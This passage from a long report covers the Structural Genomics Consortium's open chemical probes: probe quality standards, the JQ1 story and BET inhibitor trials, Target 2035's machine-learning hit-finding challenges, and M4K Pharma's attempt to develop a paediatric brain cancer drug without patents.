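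*The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) provides the main evidence. The researchers searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for the names of every protein in three families and counted the papers that mentioned each one. Edwards was one of the six authors, so the study is not independent of the SGC.

One family was the kinases, 518 enzymes that control other molecules by attaching phosphate groups to them. Up to 2002, when a full list of the human kinases came out, 50 kinases received 84 per cent of the mentions. Even with the full list available, the same 50 still received 77 per cent from 2003 to 2008 and 74 per cent in 2009, while the 300 least popular in 2002 shared 5 per cent.

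Researchers avoid little-studied proteins partly because of how science rewards people. Cheryl Arrowsmith, the SGC's chief scientist in Toronto, sat on a Canadian grant panel whose other members asked why an applicant was studying a protein that nobody worked on. She found their objection hard to counter, according to *Targeting 20,000 proteins by 2035*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. A researcher new to an obscure protein also has to make the antibodies and inhibitors before using them in experiments.

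To see how much tools matter, Isserlin and colleagues looked at nuclear hormone receptors, a family of 48 proteins. Researchers had discovered about 30 of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did. Drug companies then tried to make molecules that would switch each one on or off, and succeeded with some. By 2009, anyone could buy a high-quality chemical tool for each of the 19 most-mentioned receptors, but for only 2 of the other 29. Mentions of a receptor also tended to rise, relative to the rest of the family, after its first probe came out.

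The timing is the best reason to think that the tools caused some of the interest. The count for 2009 is weaker evidence, because suppliers stock the molecules researchers ask for, so availability is partly a result of popularity. Isserlin and colleagues accept that they can't separate causation from correlation. Their other two families also show that proteins can gain attention for reasons other than tools. The three kinases that gained the most attention after 2002 had newly discovered genetic links to disease. Among ion channels, which had few selective tools, attention also mostly followed disease genetics.

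If tools do matter, someone still has to make them. Edwards told Akst, in *Q&A*, that a tool for an unstudied protein had no commercial value and was hard to justify to a grant panel, because panels judge a project by the importance of its protein. He thought funders would have to set money aside for making such tools.

### Starting with epigenetics

The SGC was well placed to try because it was already producing purified human proteins in quantity. Susanne Müller-Knapp, who coordinates its Frankfurt laboratory, recalled people asking what else they could do with "freezers full of proteins". They chose epigenetics, the study of the chemical marks on DNA and its packaging proteins that affect which genes a cell uses. They targeted the proteins that add, remove or recognise those marks.

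The programme started in January 2009. Wellcome gave £4.1 million and GSK contributed eight full-time staff, according to SGC's *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, slides from July 2010. By then Pfizer and Novartis had each added eight more, Ontario and Sweden had put in money, and 15 academic laboratories were taking part. The SGC valued the total at more than $50 million. The staff were probably worth more than the equivalent cash, because drug companies employ many chemists experienced at turning a weak hit into a potent, selective molecule, and universities employ few.

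The SGC released a probe called UNC0638 on 1 June 2010. It put the data online before publishing a paper and planned to add new results as they came in. Within weeks it could list more than a dozen outside scientists who were using the probe or planning to, on problems including leukaemia, dormant HIV and cocaine addiction. Another early epigenetic probe, JQ1, led to clinical work.

### Making a probe

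Most probe programmes work on one protein family at a time, which Müller and colleagues consider efficient and practical. Related proteins tend to have similar pockets, so a test or a type of molecule developed for one can often be adapted for another. Chemists need the related proteins anyway, to check that a probe does not affect them.

*Donated chemical probes for open science* describes the usual steps for making a probe for a kinase. The team first sets up a test, or assay, that measures the kinase's activity in a test tube, and uses it to look for molecules that reduce that activity. A second assay then checks these molecules by a different physical method, because some molecules produce a false signal, for example by sticking to almost anything or interfering with the light that the instrument measures. Software also flags types of chemicals known to do this.

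If possible, the team also crystallizes the protein with a hit attached, to guide the chemists. The chemists then design variations of the hit, make them, test them and use the results to design the next set. In each round they have to preserve several properties at once, and a change that makes the molecule bind more tightly may stop it from entering cells.

Comparing results across the whole series is a useful check. If one version of the molecule binds the kinase 50 times more weakly than another in the test tube, but both slow cell growth equally well, the kinase is probably not the reason for the slower growth.

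In the SGC's experience, a probe takes one to two years and costs about €2 million. A company often shares the chemistry work. *Target 2035 – an update on private sector contributions* (Ackloo, Antolin and colleagues, 2023) reports four probes that Boehringer Ingelheim had developed jointly with the SGC and its partners, and three from MSD (Merck & Co.'s name outside North America). Bayer describes the arrangement as a swap in which it contributes experience of improving molecules and the academics contribute assays for the particular protein.

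### What a molecule has to do to qualify

Any scientist can call a molecule a probe, so the SGC and its partners have agreed on minimum standards. *Toward target 2035* (Tredup, Ackloo and colleagues, 2024) gives the numerical standards for EUbOPEN, a European probe project in which the SGC took part.

The molecule must act on its target at a concentration below 100 nanomolar (nM) in a test tube. For a typical small molecule, 100 nM is about 40 millionths of a gram per litre. Potency matters because almost any molecule will bind to many proteins at a high enough concentration. A potent molecule works at a low concentration, where its weaker interactions with other proteins are less of a problem.

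It must also be at least 30 times more selective for the target than for related proteins. The table shows why, using the simplest model of binding. The probe binds a fraction *c* / (*c* + *K*) of a protein's molecules, where *c* is the probe's concentration and *K* is the concentration at which it binds half of them. In this example, *K* is 100 nM for the target.

| Probe concentration | Target occupied | Relative occupied, if the probe is 30 times more selective | Relative occupied, if it is only 3 times more selective |
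|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nM | 50% | 3% | 25% |
| 1,000 nM | 91% | 25% | 77% |
| 10,000 nM | 99% | 77% | 97% |

At 1,000 nM, a probe that just meets the standard occupies nearly all of its target and a quarter of a related protein. At ten times that concentration, it occupies most of both, so researchers can no longer tell which protein caused the effect they observe.

The third requirement is evidence that the molecule reaches its target inside living cells at 1 micromolar (µM, or 1,000 nM) or less. This limit is looser than the test-tube one because the molecule must cross the cell membrane and may then compete with natural molecules for the same pocket. The limit rises to 10 µM when the probe has to block two proteins from binding at a shallow surface, which gives a small molecule little to hold on to. According to EUbOPEN, the probe should also not poison cells below 10 µM unless it does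 so by acting on its target.

Finally, the probe should come with a negative control where feasible. The control is a near-copy of the probe that doesn't affect the target, often because chemists have altered a part of the molecule needed for binding. A researcher treats one dish of cells with the probe and another with the control. If both have the same effect, the target is probably not the cause. If only the probe has the effect, the result is less conclusive, because the alteration may also have stopped the control from binding to some unknown protein. A second probe with a different chemical structure helps because it is unlikely to have the same side effects.

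The standards are different for probes that form a permanent bond with their target. SGC's *Chemical Tools* calls for a measurement of how fast the bond forms and, preferably, a check against all the proteins in a cell. The control should ideally keep the probe's reactive part, so researchers can see what that part does by itself.

### How a poor probe misleads

Arrowsmith's example of a bad tool is DZNep, which many papers have described as an inhibitor of EZH2, a protein that many cancer researchers study. EZH2 is a methyltransferase, an enzyme that attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to other molecules. "It does inhibit EZH2," Arrowsmith told ASBMB. "It inhibits everything." DZNep interferes with the cell's handling of the substance that supplies methyl groups to every methyltransferase, so its effects are not limited to EZH2.

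If tumour cells stop growing when a researcher adds DZNep, the cause could be inhibition of EZH2 or of any of the cell's other methyltransferases. A paper that attributes the effect to EZH2 may still pass peer review, and other laboratories may replicate the result, because the cells do stop growing. Arrowsmith said that chemical suppliers were still selling DZNep as a specific EZH2 inhibitor years after its problems became known.

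This matters to drug companies because they choose targets partly from academic papers. Merck KGaA, a German company unrelated to Merck & Co., told Ackloo and colleagues that poor probes had led to wrong conclusions about disease, and so to spending on drug projects that will probably never help patients.

Unsuitable tools also seem to be common. The Chemical Probes Portal, a website where experts rate published compounds, had received about 400 compounds by 2018. Only 125 earned at least three out of four stars, the minimum rating for the site to recommend a compound.

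### Two reviews, then release

Two committees review each SGC probe before its release. The first consists of people from the SGC and its partners, including some who did not work on the project. In June 2017, scientists from eight drug companies met in Frankfurt for two days to review the first 30 proposals for donated probes. They questioned one another's data and suggested further work. They had reason to be strict with a competitor's molecule because their own colleagues might later rely on it.

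The second committee consists of independent academics and guards against the partners' shared interest in announcing as many probes as possible. Neither committee appears to repeat the experiments, so the reviews depend on the data the developers present.

Researchers can then order the probe under the click-through trust agreement or buy it from a chemical supplier. An information sheet recommends how to use it in cells. Vendors earn little from the controls and are often reluctant to stock them. Researchers often leave controls out to save money or because they have already done the experiment without one. One proposed remedy was a trial kit containing both the probe and its control.

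### Probes that companies already had

Companies also had suitable molecules left over from drug projects. In 2014, GSK released 367 kinase inhibitors that it had already described in publications. It first had to agree on a simplified contract with its lawyers. In 2018, seven companies (AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Janssen, MSD, Pfizer and Takeda) were each donating ten compounds through the SGC.

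*Donated chemical probes for open science* values these 70 probes at €140 million or more, based on the usual €2 million per probe. This is a fair estimate of what it would cost to make them from scratch, but it greatly overstates what the companies gave up, since they had already spent the money in the hope of getting a drug.

The companies hadn't always checked whether the donated molecules were selective for one protein, because a drug doesn't have to be selective as long as it is safe and effective. They also hadn't made control compounds. The SGC and its partners planned to test every probe and control in more than 500 assays. Companies occasionally withdrew a candidate that needed too much extra testing and offered another.

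Müller-Knapp says companies donate probes because they want academic papers to be more reliable. Arrowsmith pointed out that donors can also keep their patents. Janssen's reason was that sharing probes across the industry helps companies decide sooner whether to pursue a target. According to the SGC, companies and academics had donated more than 140 probes by June 2026.

Donated probes do less than new ones to extend research to more proteins. A company has a good molecule for a protein because it once thought the protein was worth a drug project, and the 2018 list included many well-known targets, such as a cannabinoid receptor and the cancer-related kinase c-MET.

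EUbOPEN combined both approaches. It began in 2020 with 22 partners from universities and industry, and planned to develop 50 new probes and collect 50 donated ones by May 2025. The new probes were mainly for two difficult groups of proteins: E3 ligases, which mark other proteins for destruction, and solute carriers, which move substances across membranes. By late 2024, EUbOPEN had sent out more than 6,000 samples of probes and controls.

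The project ended in October 2025 with about 200 probes, according to *Supporting LIGAND-AI's search for ligands for understudied targets* (2026), a post by the team behind ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules. That would be twice the number planned, but the figure doesn't separate new probes from donated ones. The SGC's own totals rose by only about 150 between early 2021 and June 2026, so ChEMBL's team may have rounded up or counted probes that the SGC doesn't.

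EUbOPEN also assembled a library of less selective compounds, which it calls chemogenomic compounds, aiming to cover a third of the proteins considered suitable for drugs. Researchers test several of these compounds and compare their effects. Suppose compound 1 blocks proteins A and B, compound 2 blocks B and C, and compound 3 blocks A and C. If the first two kill a tumour cell and the third doesn't, blocking B is the likely cause. The method depends on accurate information about what each compound blocks. When Tredup and colleagues checked candidates for the kinase set, they rejected 30 per cent, mostly because the compounds were less potent or selective than published data had suggested.

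### Target 2035

These methods can't produce a probe for every human protein by 2035. At €2 million each, 20,000 probes would cost €40 billion. The SGC and its partners have made a little over 200 in about 17 years, and at that rate the rest would take more than 1,500 years. When Target 2035 launched in November 2020, Edwards said that making probes the way the SGC had made its first 100 "won't scale". He also called the 2035 date aspirational.

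The first phase, from 2020 to 2025, mostly involved collecting existing compounds, recruiting collaborators and testing technologies. In July 2025 the SGC and its partners published a roadmap for the second phase, written by 78 people from 30 organisations. The second phase concentrates on finding hits, which *Protein-ligand data at scale to support machine learning* (2025) calls a key bottleneck in making probes. According to SGC's *Transforming Hit-Finding into a Computational Endeavor* (2025), laboratories will screen more than 2,000 varied proteins over five years to supply training data for machine learning.

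The laboratories are using two screening methods. In the first, chemists build a DNA-encoded library, a mixture that can contain billions of molecules, each attached to a strand of DNA that records how the molecule was made. They add the protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick to it, and read the DNA to identify the molecules that remain. This method produces many false positives. Running the same library against every protein should help, because a molecule that appears to bind to hundreds of unrelated proteins is probably a false positive.

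The second method, affinity selection mass spectrometry, uses molecules without DNA tags. Scientists mix them with the protein, separate out those that bind, and identify them by their mass. SGC's *Open Data* describes a library of 500,000 compounds developed with drug companies, and SGC expects the library to yield over 50 million measurements. The plan is to publish both positive and negative results. Negative results are needed because a model trained only on successful molecules can't learn what makes others fail.

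The largest project in this phase is LIGAND-AI, which Pfizer and the SGC lead. It has 18 partners in nine countries and a budget of more than €60 million over five years, according to SGC's *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery* (2026). Spread over 2,000 proteins, the budget is about €30,000 per protein, compared with €2 million for a probe. But that buys binding data and perhaps some hits. Chemists would still have to make the hits potent and selective, show that they work in cells, and find controls.

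Edwards wants to follow the example of AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which the SGC and many others had helped to fill. The SGC wants AIRCHECK, its online platform for the screening data, to provide the training data for models that work with small molecules. Machine-learning researchers can join the associated network, MAINFRAME, for free. The comparison with AlphaFold is encouraging, but predicting hits may be harder. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, while a hit-finding model has to judge an almost unlimited number of possible molecules for each protein.

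AIRCHECK is also less open than the Protein Data Bank about chemical structures. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *DELBERT-2* that AIRCHECK releases molecules from DNA-encoded libraries only as fingerprints, which are lists of numbers that record which structural features a molecule has. This keeps the owners' structures confidential. Researchers can train a model on the fingerprints but can't use the many methods that need the full structure.

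### Results so far

The CACHE challenges, which the Canadian non-profit Conscience runs with the SGC, are the oldest tests of computational hit-finding connected with Target 2035. Each team chooses up to 100 molecules that it expects to bind to a given protein, and a laboratory buys and tests them. Teams with a promising result can then choose up to 50 similar molecules for a second round.

In the third challenge, on a coronavirus protein, 23 teams chose a total of 1,739 molecules. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of these molecules, from nine teams, passed the first round. The organisers had asked for new types of molecule, but 27 of the 28 imitated the same part of the protein's natural partner as earlier inhibitors did. The exception bound at 28 µM, 280 times too weak for a probe. The first challenge also produced few new molecules and weak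 binding.

Conscience announced the results of the fifth challenge in August 2026. Several teams found new molecules that blocked a receptor linked to obesity. Most of these teams used a predicted structure of the receptor, but the most potent molecule came from a team that worked only from molecules already known to bind to it. Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026) acknowledges that the series has not yet produced a breakthrough. But all five completed challenges began before 2024, so they show what the methods could do without the large datasets that Target 2035 is now creating.

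Only a few results have come from the new data. Hu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Waterloo in Canada, trained a model on 2.5 million molecules from AIRCHECK and tested it on six proteins. Its top 100 choices contained about 13 times as many binders as a random selection. Without the initial training on all the molecules, they contained about 12 times as many, so the extra data helped only slightly. The team tested the model on held-back parts of the same screens, so choosing a molecule that a screen had wrongly marked as a binder would count as a success.

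The first Target 2035 challenge with DREAM, an organisation that runs scientific competitions, was a more demanding test. Teams trained their models on a DNA-encoded library screen of a protein called WDR91, then had to find 145 confirmed hits among about 370,000 other molecules, according to DREAM Challenges. Successful teams then picked new molecules from a catalogue of 4.4 million for laboratory testing. Conscience's *Lessons from the first DREAM Target 2035 DEL-ML Challenge Webinar* (2026) reports that some of these molecules bind to WDR91, but doesn't give their number or potency. The choice of training data affected a team's success more than the design of its model did, which supports the SGC's decision to spend its money on data.

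The second challenge concerns PGK2, an enzyme that sperm need to swim and a possible contraceptive target. This time, according to CACHE, the teams get the full chemical structures from a screen of nearly a billion compounds.

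## Can research released without patents lead to medicines?

Several drugs related to SGC chemical probes have reached human trials, but no drug clearly developed from a probe appears to have been approved. The companies developing these drugs patented their own molecules, which the SGC's no-patent rule allows. M4K Pharma, a small company that grew out of the SGC, is trying to bring a medicine to patients without patenting anything. It hopes to apply for its first human trial in 2027.

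### The problem with publishing first

Nobody can patent a molecule that is already public, so if one company pays for its trials, others can copy the resulting drug. *Open Access Could Transform Drug Discovery* (Arshad, Smith and colleagues, 2016) puts the cost of a new drug at $1.8 billion, largely because so many candidates fail. A company that copies the finished drug doesn't pay for those failures, so it can make a profit at a price too low to repay the developer. Every company would therefore rather have another run the trials, and a promising molecule could sit unused for years.

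A company that experiments with an open probe and then designs a new molecule can still patent that molecule, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The SGC expects its probes to lead to medicines in this way, and its best-known example is a probe called JQ1.

### How JQ1 came about

JQ1 blocks the four related BET proteins, which recognise chemical marks on the packaging around DNA. These proteins help switch on nearby genes, including some that make cells grow. In NUT midline carcinoma, a rare and incurable cancer, the gene for the BET protein BRD4 has fused with another gene, and the resulting protein makes the tumour grow.

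GSK's scientists were already helping with the SGC's epigenetic probes and knew a good deal about this type of protein. Lee writes that their advice led to a project on BRD4 and NUT midline carcinoma. The SGC's Oxford laboratory started the project in January 2010 with James Bradner's group at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard teaching hospital, according to Müller-Knapp and Tredup (2022) in *Open Science in Public Private Partnerships*. Within 11 months, the two groups had designed, made and tested JQ1.

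Filippakopoulos, Qi and colleagues (2010), in *Selective inhibition of BET bromodomains*, started from a patent document reporting a finding by the Japanese company Mitsubishi that certain simple molecules bind to BRD4. They modelled how such molecules would fit into the protein's pocket and designed JQ1 to fit it well. JQ1 bound to BRD4's two pockets at about 50 and 90 nM, and they found no significant binding to similar proteins outside the BET family. JQ1's mirror image didn't bind, so it could serve as the negative control. In mice carrying human NUT midline carcinoma, 18 days of treatment with JQ1 shrank the tumours and prolonged survival.

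GSK had meanwhile found its own BET inhibitor, I-BET. Its chemists had been looking for molecules that raise levels of a protein that helps carry cholesterol, and only later worked out that their best hit acted on BET proteins. The JQ1 and I-BET papers came out together in December 2010 and presented JQ1 as a cancer compound and I-BET as an anti-inflammatory one. According to Müller-Knapp and Tredup, JQ1 was distributed to more than 100 laboratories the following month. Within half a year, researchers using the two compounds and a third from Pfizer had linked BET proteins to leukaemia, multiple myeloma, septic shock, an enlarged heart and HIV infection.

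GSK registered the first human trial of a BET inhibitor in April 2012. Lee credits the trial to studies that researchers had done with the open probes. Those studies may have influenced which patients GSK chose. The trial enrolled people with NUT midline carcinoma, the subject of the JQ1 paper, even though GSK had introduced I-BET as a treatment for inflammation. The studies weren't the source of GSK's molecule, because GSK already had it.

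### Did anyone patent JQ1?

Dana-Farber applied for a patent on BET inhibitors on 14 May 2010, four months before the JQ1 paper appeared online. The US patent office granted it in March 2015 as Bradner and Qi (2015), *Compositions and methods for treating neoplasia, inflammatory disease and other disorders*. It lists Bradner and his chemist Jun Qi as inventors, but no SGC scientist. Two more patents with the same title followed, Bradner and Qi (2016) and Bradner and Qi (2019). The 2015 patent also cites international patent applications for using such compounds in leukaemia, metabolic disease and male contraception.

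The description in the 2015 patent seems to cover JQ1. It defines a large family of molecules by a general formula and lists the side groups that each position may carry. At the relevant position, it excludes the methyl and ethyl versions of one group but names the t-butyl version, which JQ1 has. The claims, which determine what the owner can enforce, are much narrower. They cover a short list of individual compounds, shown as drawings, and it is unclear from the wording whether JQ1 is one of them.

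The SGC's most famous open compound wasn't clearly free of patents. The SGC kept its promise, because none of its scientists applied for a patent. Whether Dana-Farber broke a promise depends on what the SGC asked of it. Walter (2019) reports in *Forgoing Patents, Open Science Firm Aims to Accelerate Drug Discovery* that the SGC's policy had applied to collaborators since 2006. However, the 2017 policy only required the SGC to ask for their agreement.

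Bradner also founded a company, Tensha Therapeutics, to develop TEN-010, a close relative of JQ1 that he and Qi invented later. Genomenon's drug database entry *TEN-010* lists JQ2 as another name for it. Tensha announced that Roche would buy the company for $115 million in cash, plus up to $420 million if the drug met later goals. The sale was due to close in early 2016, when TEN-010 was in two early trials. The drug hasn't become a medicine, so Roche probably never paid most of the $420 million.

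Tensha is a fairly direct counterexample to the objection about novelty. Investors funded its BET inhibitor even though JQ1, a closely related molecule, was already public and in laboratories around the world. But Tensha's founder had helped make JQ1 and knew the chemistry better than almost anybody, an advantage that publication couldn't give to everyone.

### Did giving JQ1 away make a difference?

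Arshad and colleagues tried to measure this. They searched databases for papers and patents on JQ1 and on similar compounds that their developers had not made openly available. More researchers, from a wider range of fields, had taken up JQ1, and it had led to more later patents. Max Morgan, the SGC's general counsel, cites the study in *Patents & Open Science in New Drug Innovation* (2025) for a count of 85 patent families held by companies, some of them SGC members. (A patent family is the set of patents on one invention in different countries.)

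This is good evidence that publishing a probe doesn't stop companies from patenting related molecules, but weaker evidence that openness caused the extra research. JQ1 was one of the first two BET inhibitors in the scientific literature, it appeared in *Nature*, and it worked in mice with an incurable cancer. Many researchers might have studied it even if they had needed to sign a contract to get it. Lee notes that researchers focused disproportionately on the earliest probes and neglected equally open ones that came later, which suggests that being first mattered a lot.

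Because of Dana-Farber's patent application, the study doesn't provide much evidence about the no-patent rule either. JQ1 stood out because any laboratory could get it quickly and use it without negotiating.

A funder could test this with an experiment, though nobody appears to have done so. If it planned to make 20 probes, it could give away ten chosen at random, supply the other ten under ordinary contracts, and then compare the papers, patents and trials that followed.

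### How BET inhibitors have done in patients

Lee lists 12 trials of six BET inhibitors by early 2015. Small companies sponsored nine of the first ten trials, which he takes as a sign that open research lets a wider range of organisations develop drugs. By 2022 the SGC counted more than 30 trials.

The table covers five of the six drugs. Most of it comes from Quinlan and Brennan (2021), *Chemogenomics for drug discovery*, a review of clinical candidates that resemble or derive from chemical probes.

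| Drug | Developer | Connection with JQ1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BET762 (molibresib) | GSK | Similar structure, but GSK found it independently | Some patients improved, but responses didn't last |
| OTX015 | OncoEthix, then Merck & Co. | Almost the same structure, but first found in a search for molecules that stop cells sticking together | Merck ended the programme after it failed to help most patients |
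| CPI-0610 (pelabresib) | Constellation | Chemists used JQ1 as a model | Reached a large final-stage trial |
| TEN-010 | Tensha, then Roche | Invented by two of JQ1's creators | Not on the market |
| ABBV-075 (mivebresib) | AbbVie | AbbVie found its own starting point, then compared it with JQ1's structure | Stopped tumour growth in a modest share of patients, with little other benefit |

JQ1 is known to have contributed to only three of these drugs. Quinlan and Brennan group I-BET762 and OTX015 with the drugs derived from JQ1, but their account of how chemists found the two molecules suggests that neither was.

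Pelabresib, a BET inhibitor, has got furthest. MorphoSys, which was developing it by then, reported in November 2023 on a trial in 430 people with myelofibrosis, a cancer of the bone marrow that enlarges the spleen. The spleen shrank by a large amount in 66 per cent of patients who took pelabresib with the standard drug ruxolitinib, compared with 35 per cent of those who took ruxolitinib and a placebo. The difference in symptoms was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Novartis bought MorphoSys in 2024 and then delayed applying for approval so that it could follow the patients for longer. No BET inhibitor appears to have reached the market by 2026.

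These results don't count heavily against open probes, because most drugs fail in trials whoever discovered the target. But they bear on the claim that openness prevents waste. Müller-Knapp and Tredup blame secrecy for several cases in which companies ran parallel trials of similar drugs that all failed. Something similar happened with BET inhibitors after JQ1's release, even though the early research was public. At least six companies took separate molecules into trials and tested several of them on the same kinds of cancer. Sharing a probe helps companies agree on which protein looks interesting, and they may then all pursue it at once. To avoid that, they would also have to share their trial results early, which the SGC's rule doesn't require.

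### Other drugs that followed SGC probes

WDR5 is another protein that helps to control genes. The SGC solved its structure, then worked with the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research (OICR) to make an open probe for it, OICR-9429. Other researchers used the structure and the probe to link WDR5 to leukaemias and solid tumours. The OICR team then designed new, patentable molecules, which a spin-off company called Propellon Therapeutics took on. According to Morgan, Celgene announced a deal with Propellon worth more than $1 billion in February 2019. Most of the money in such deals usually depends on the drug succeeding, so Propellon may have received only a small part of the total.

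As with Tensha, the people who made the open probe also made the commercial molecule. Morgan says the OICR team could act quickly because of expertise it had gained from the open project. The chance to gain such expertise gives laboratories and companies a good reason to join SGC projects even though they can't own the results.

The clearest case of an outside company building on an SGC probe is CCS1477, a cancer drug from the British company CellCentric. SGC researchers had made a probe called CBP-30, which blocks two proteins that help to switch genes on. Liver enzymes destroyed CBP-30 within an hour in laboratory tests, so it could not have worked as a pill. CCS1477 has the same chemical core, and some of the molecules in CellCentric's patents are almost identical to the probe. But CCS1477 binds to its targets more than ten times as tightly as CBP-30 and survives in the body long enough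 to be useful. It entered trials in July 2018, first for prostate cancer and later for blood cancers.

Other drugs have looser links to the SGC's probes. Morgan lists pinometostat, a leukaemia drug from the American company Epizyme, among the clinical programmes that SGC probes made possible. But according to Quinlan and Brennan, Epizyme made the original molecule and developed pinometostat from it, and the SGC's probe was a modified version of that original. Pinometostat showed no clinical activity when given alone. Epizyme also worked on a sickle cell drug that may have been inspired by the SGC's probe UNC0638, but stopped before any trial because of possible toxicity. The company won US approval in 2020 for tazemetostat, which blocks the cancer protein EZH2, but that drug came from one of Epizyme's own probes.

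It is therefore hard to say how many drugs the SGC's work has led to. Walter reports that Edwards told an audience in 2019 that SGC science had led to more than 40 clinical trials. In 2022 Müller-Knapp and Tredup gave a total of more than 25, including programmes still in late laboratory testing. Neither figure came with criteria for deciding whether a trial had depended on a probe.

### M4K Pharma

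In all of these cases, a company had a patent by the time it needed money for trials. M4K Pharma (Medicines for Kids) started work in November 2017 to see whether a company could manage without one. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* (Morgan, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) sets out the plan. Edwards co-wrote the paper, and Morgan now runs the charity that owns the company.

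M4K Pharma is working on diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma (DIPG), a tumour of the brain stem that kills 98 per cent of the children who get it, according to OICR. Surgeons can rarely operate safely there, and chemotherapy has not improved on radiotherapy. In about a quarter of cases, the tumour has a mutation that makes a protein called ALK2 overactive. The company is looking for a molecule that blocks ALK2 and can pass from the blood into the brain. Nobody yet knows whether blocking ALK2 will help these children.

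The Agora Open Science Trust, a Canadian charity, owns all of M4K Pharma. No scientist, executive or funder has shares or a right to royalties, and any profit goes to the charity. Morgan and colleagues considered this essential, because people would be reluctant to give their work away if they thought somebody else might get rich from it. Charles River Laboratories, a large contract research company, let its British chemists spend working time on the project, and another contractor tested compounds for free. Scientists from Bayer, AbbVie and Boehringer Ingelheim gave advice, including lessons from projects their companies had dropped.

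The team holds monthly meetings about its chemistry and posts the recordings on YouTube. The recordings keep collaborators informed and make each new molecule public, so no outsider can patent it later.

### Protection without a patent

M4K Pharma is relying on regulatory exclusivity, a period during which a regulator will not approve copies of a drug. It comes in two main forms.

The first is data exclusivity. A company that makes a generic copy can normally rely on the original developer's trials and show only that its version is equivalent. Data exclusivity prevents this for a set number of years. A competitor could still run its own full set of trials, but copying the drug would then be expensive.

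Orphan-drug exclusivity is stronger but applies only to rare diseases, which in the United States means those with fewer than 200,000 patients. The regulator won't approve the same drug for the same disease from anyone else, even a competitor that has run its own trials, though it can still approve a different drug.

Both kinds of exclusivity start when the regulator approves the drug, whereas part of a patent's term passes during the trials. Both are also available for a molecule that has been public for years. Morgan and colleagues list the periods of exclusivity that an ALK2 drug for DIPG could receive, including extensions for testing in children.

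| Market | Data exclusivity | Orphan-drug exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.5 years | 7.5 years |
| European Union | 10 years | 12 years |
| Canada | 8.5 years | None |
| Japan | 8 years | 10 years |

The two periods run at the same time, so only the longer one matters. (Japan gets the same effect through a rule that delays generics while the regulator monitors a new drug.) The main patent on a new drug in the United States lasts an average of about 11 or 12 years after approval. In Europe the protection therefore lasts about as long as a patent, but in the United States, where drug prices are usually highest, it is roughly four years shorter.

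Morgan and colleagues list 26 drugs as evidence that companies will accept data exclusivity in place of patents. The drugs, which include the antidepressant citalopram and the schizophrenia drug clozapine, reached the American market between 1986 and 2014 with data exclusivity and no patent in the regulator's public register. But that is only about one drug a year, when the regulator commonly approved two dozen or more. Companies had also discovered citalopram and clozapine long before and were already selling them in Europe. Morgan acknowledges that many unpatented products on the register are old or naturally occurring compounds. These drugs show that exclusivity can pay for bringing a known molecule into a new market, but inventing a molecule costs more and fails far more often.

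Exclusivity also gives no protection before approval, so a competitor could take M4K Pharma's published results and try to reach the regulator first. Morgan thinks this is unlikely because the project is too unattractive to commercial companies at the start, and by the time it looks promising, a competitor would be years behind. M4K Pharma's *Curation policy* also says that the company may release some datasets and study reports for research only and forbid their use in commercial applications or submissions to regulators. This is less open than the SGC's own policy. Although M4K Pharma gives up ownership of the molecule, it keeps control of the evidence that the molecule works because it plans to license that evidence to a manufacturer.

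Some countries offer weaker protection for open projects. International trade rules only require governments to protect undisclosed trial data. In countries that protect nothing more, a company that publishes its data may lose its exclusivity. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan also protect published data.

### Would anyone invest?

Morgan has modelled the finances of a DIPG drug priced at $10,000 for a course of treatment, with 500 patients a year. The table compares investing before human trials with waiting to invest until early trials suggest the drug works. The last row is the value of the investment today, after allowing for the chance of failure and the years of waiting.

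| | Investing before human trials | Investing after promising early trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 10% | 59% |
| Money needed | $59.6 million | $32.1 million |
| Profit if the drug is approved | $2.6 million | $36.3 million |
| Value today | −$12.3 million | +$0.5 million |

In the first case, nobody seeking a profit would invest at this price, with or without a patent. A patent would help only if its owner charged far more, which M4K Pharma wants to avoid. Morgan and colleagues give the example of ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. A patients' charity put $75 million into developing it and later sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion, but had set no limit on the drug's price. The manufacturer launched it at over $300,000 per patient per year.

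The investor comes out ahead in the second case because donors have already paid for the risky part. They would have to give $27.5 million, the difference between the two investments, and get nothing back. The investor's gain is still only half a million dollars on $32 million, so a slightly lower price or a few wrong assumptions would wipe it out. The figure of 500 patients also looks optimistic. Only a quarter of the children diagnosed have the ALK2 mutation. If they alone took the drug, reaching 500 patients would require about 2,000 diagnoses a year. The United States has only a few hundred, so M4K Pharma would need to sell the drug in many countries.

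A priority review voucher could help much more. The US regulator has awarded these vouchers to companies that win approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease. The holder can use the voucher to get a different drug reviewed faster, or sell it. Morgan puts the going price at about $100 million, which is 20 times the yearly sales in his model. With a share of that money, a manufacturer could afford to let generic companies sell the drug from the first day. But the scheme depends on the US Congress renewing it. As of 2025 it was due to lapse in 2026, and M4K Pharma needs it to be in place when its drug is approved, well after 2027. *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* (Sullivan and Gold, 2024) cites an audit which found that vouchers tended to encourage drugs similar to existing ones.

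Doing without patents rules out venture capital in the early years. Morgan and colleagues play this down, noting that venture capital supplies only about $10 billion of the roughly $300 billion spent on biomedical research each year. The comparison is misleading because drug companies spend much of the $300 billion on their own projects, and M4K Pharma can't apply for that money.

### How far M4K Pharma has got

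In September 2025, after nearly eight years, the team chose a molecule called M4K2009 to take towards human trials. Researchers had examined more than 800 compounds, according to the DIPG / DMG Resource Network, a patient organisation. Conscience, one of the project's funders, reports in *Agora Open Science Trust selects lead development candidate for pediatric brain cancer* (2025) that M4K2009 reached the brain and was potent, selective and well tolerated in laboratory and animal tests.

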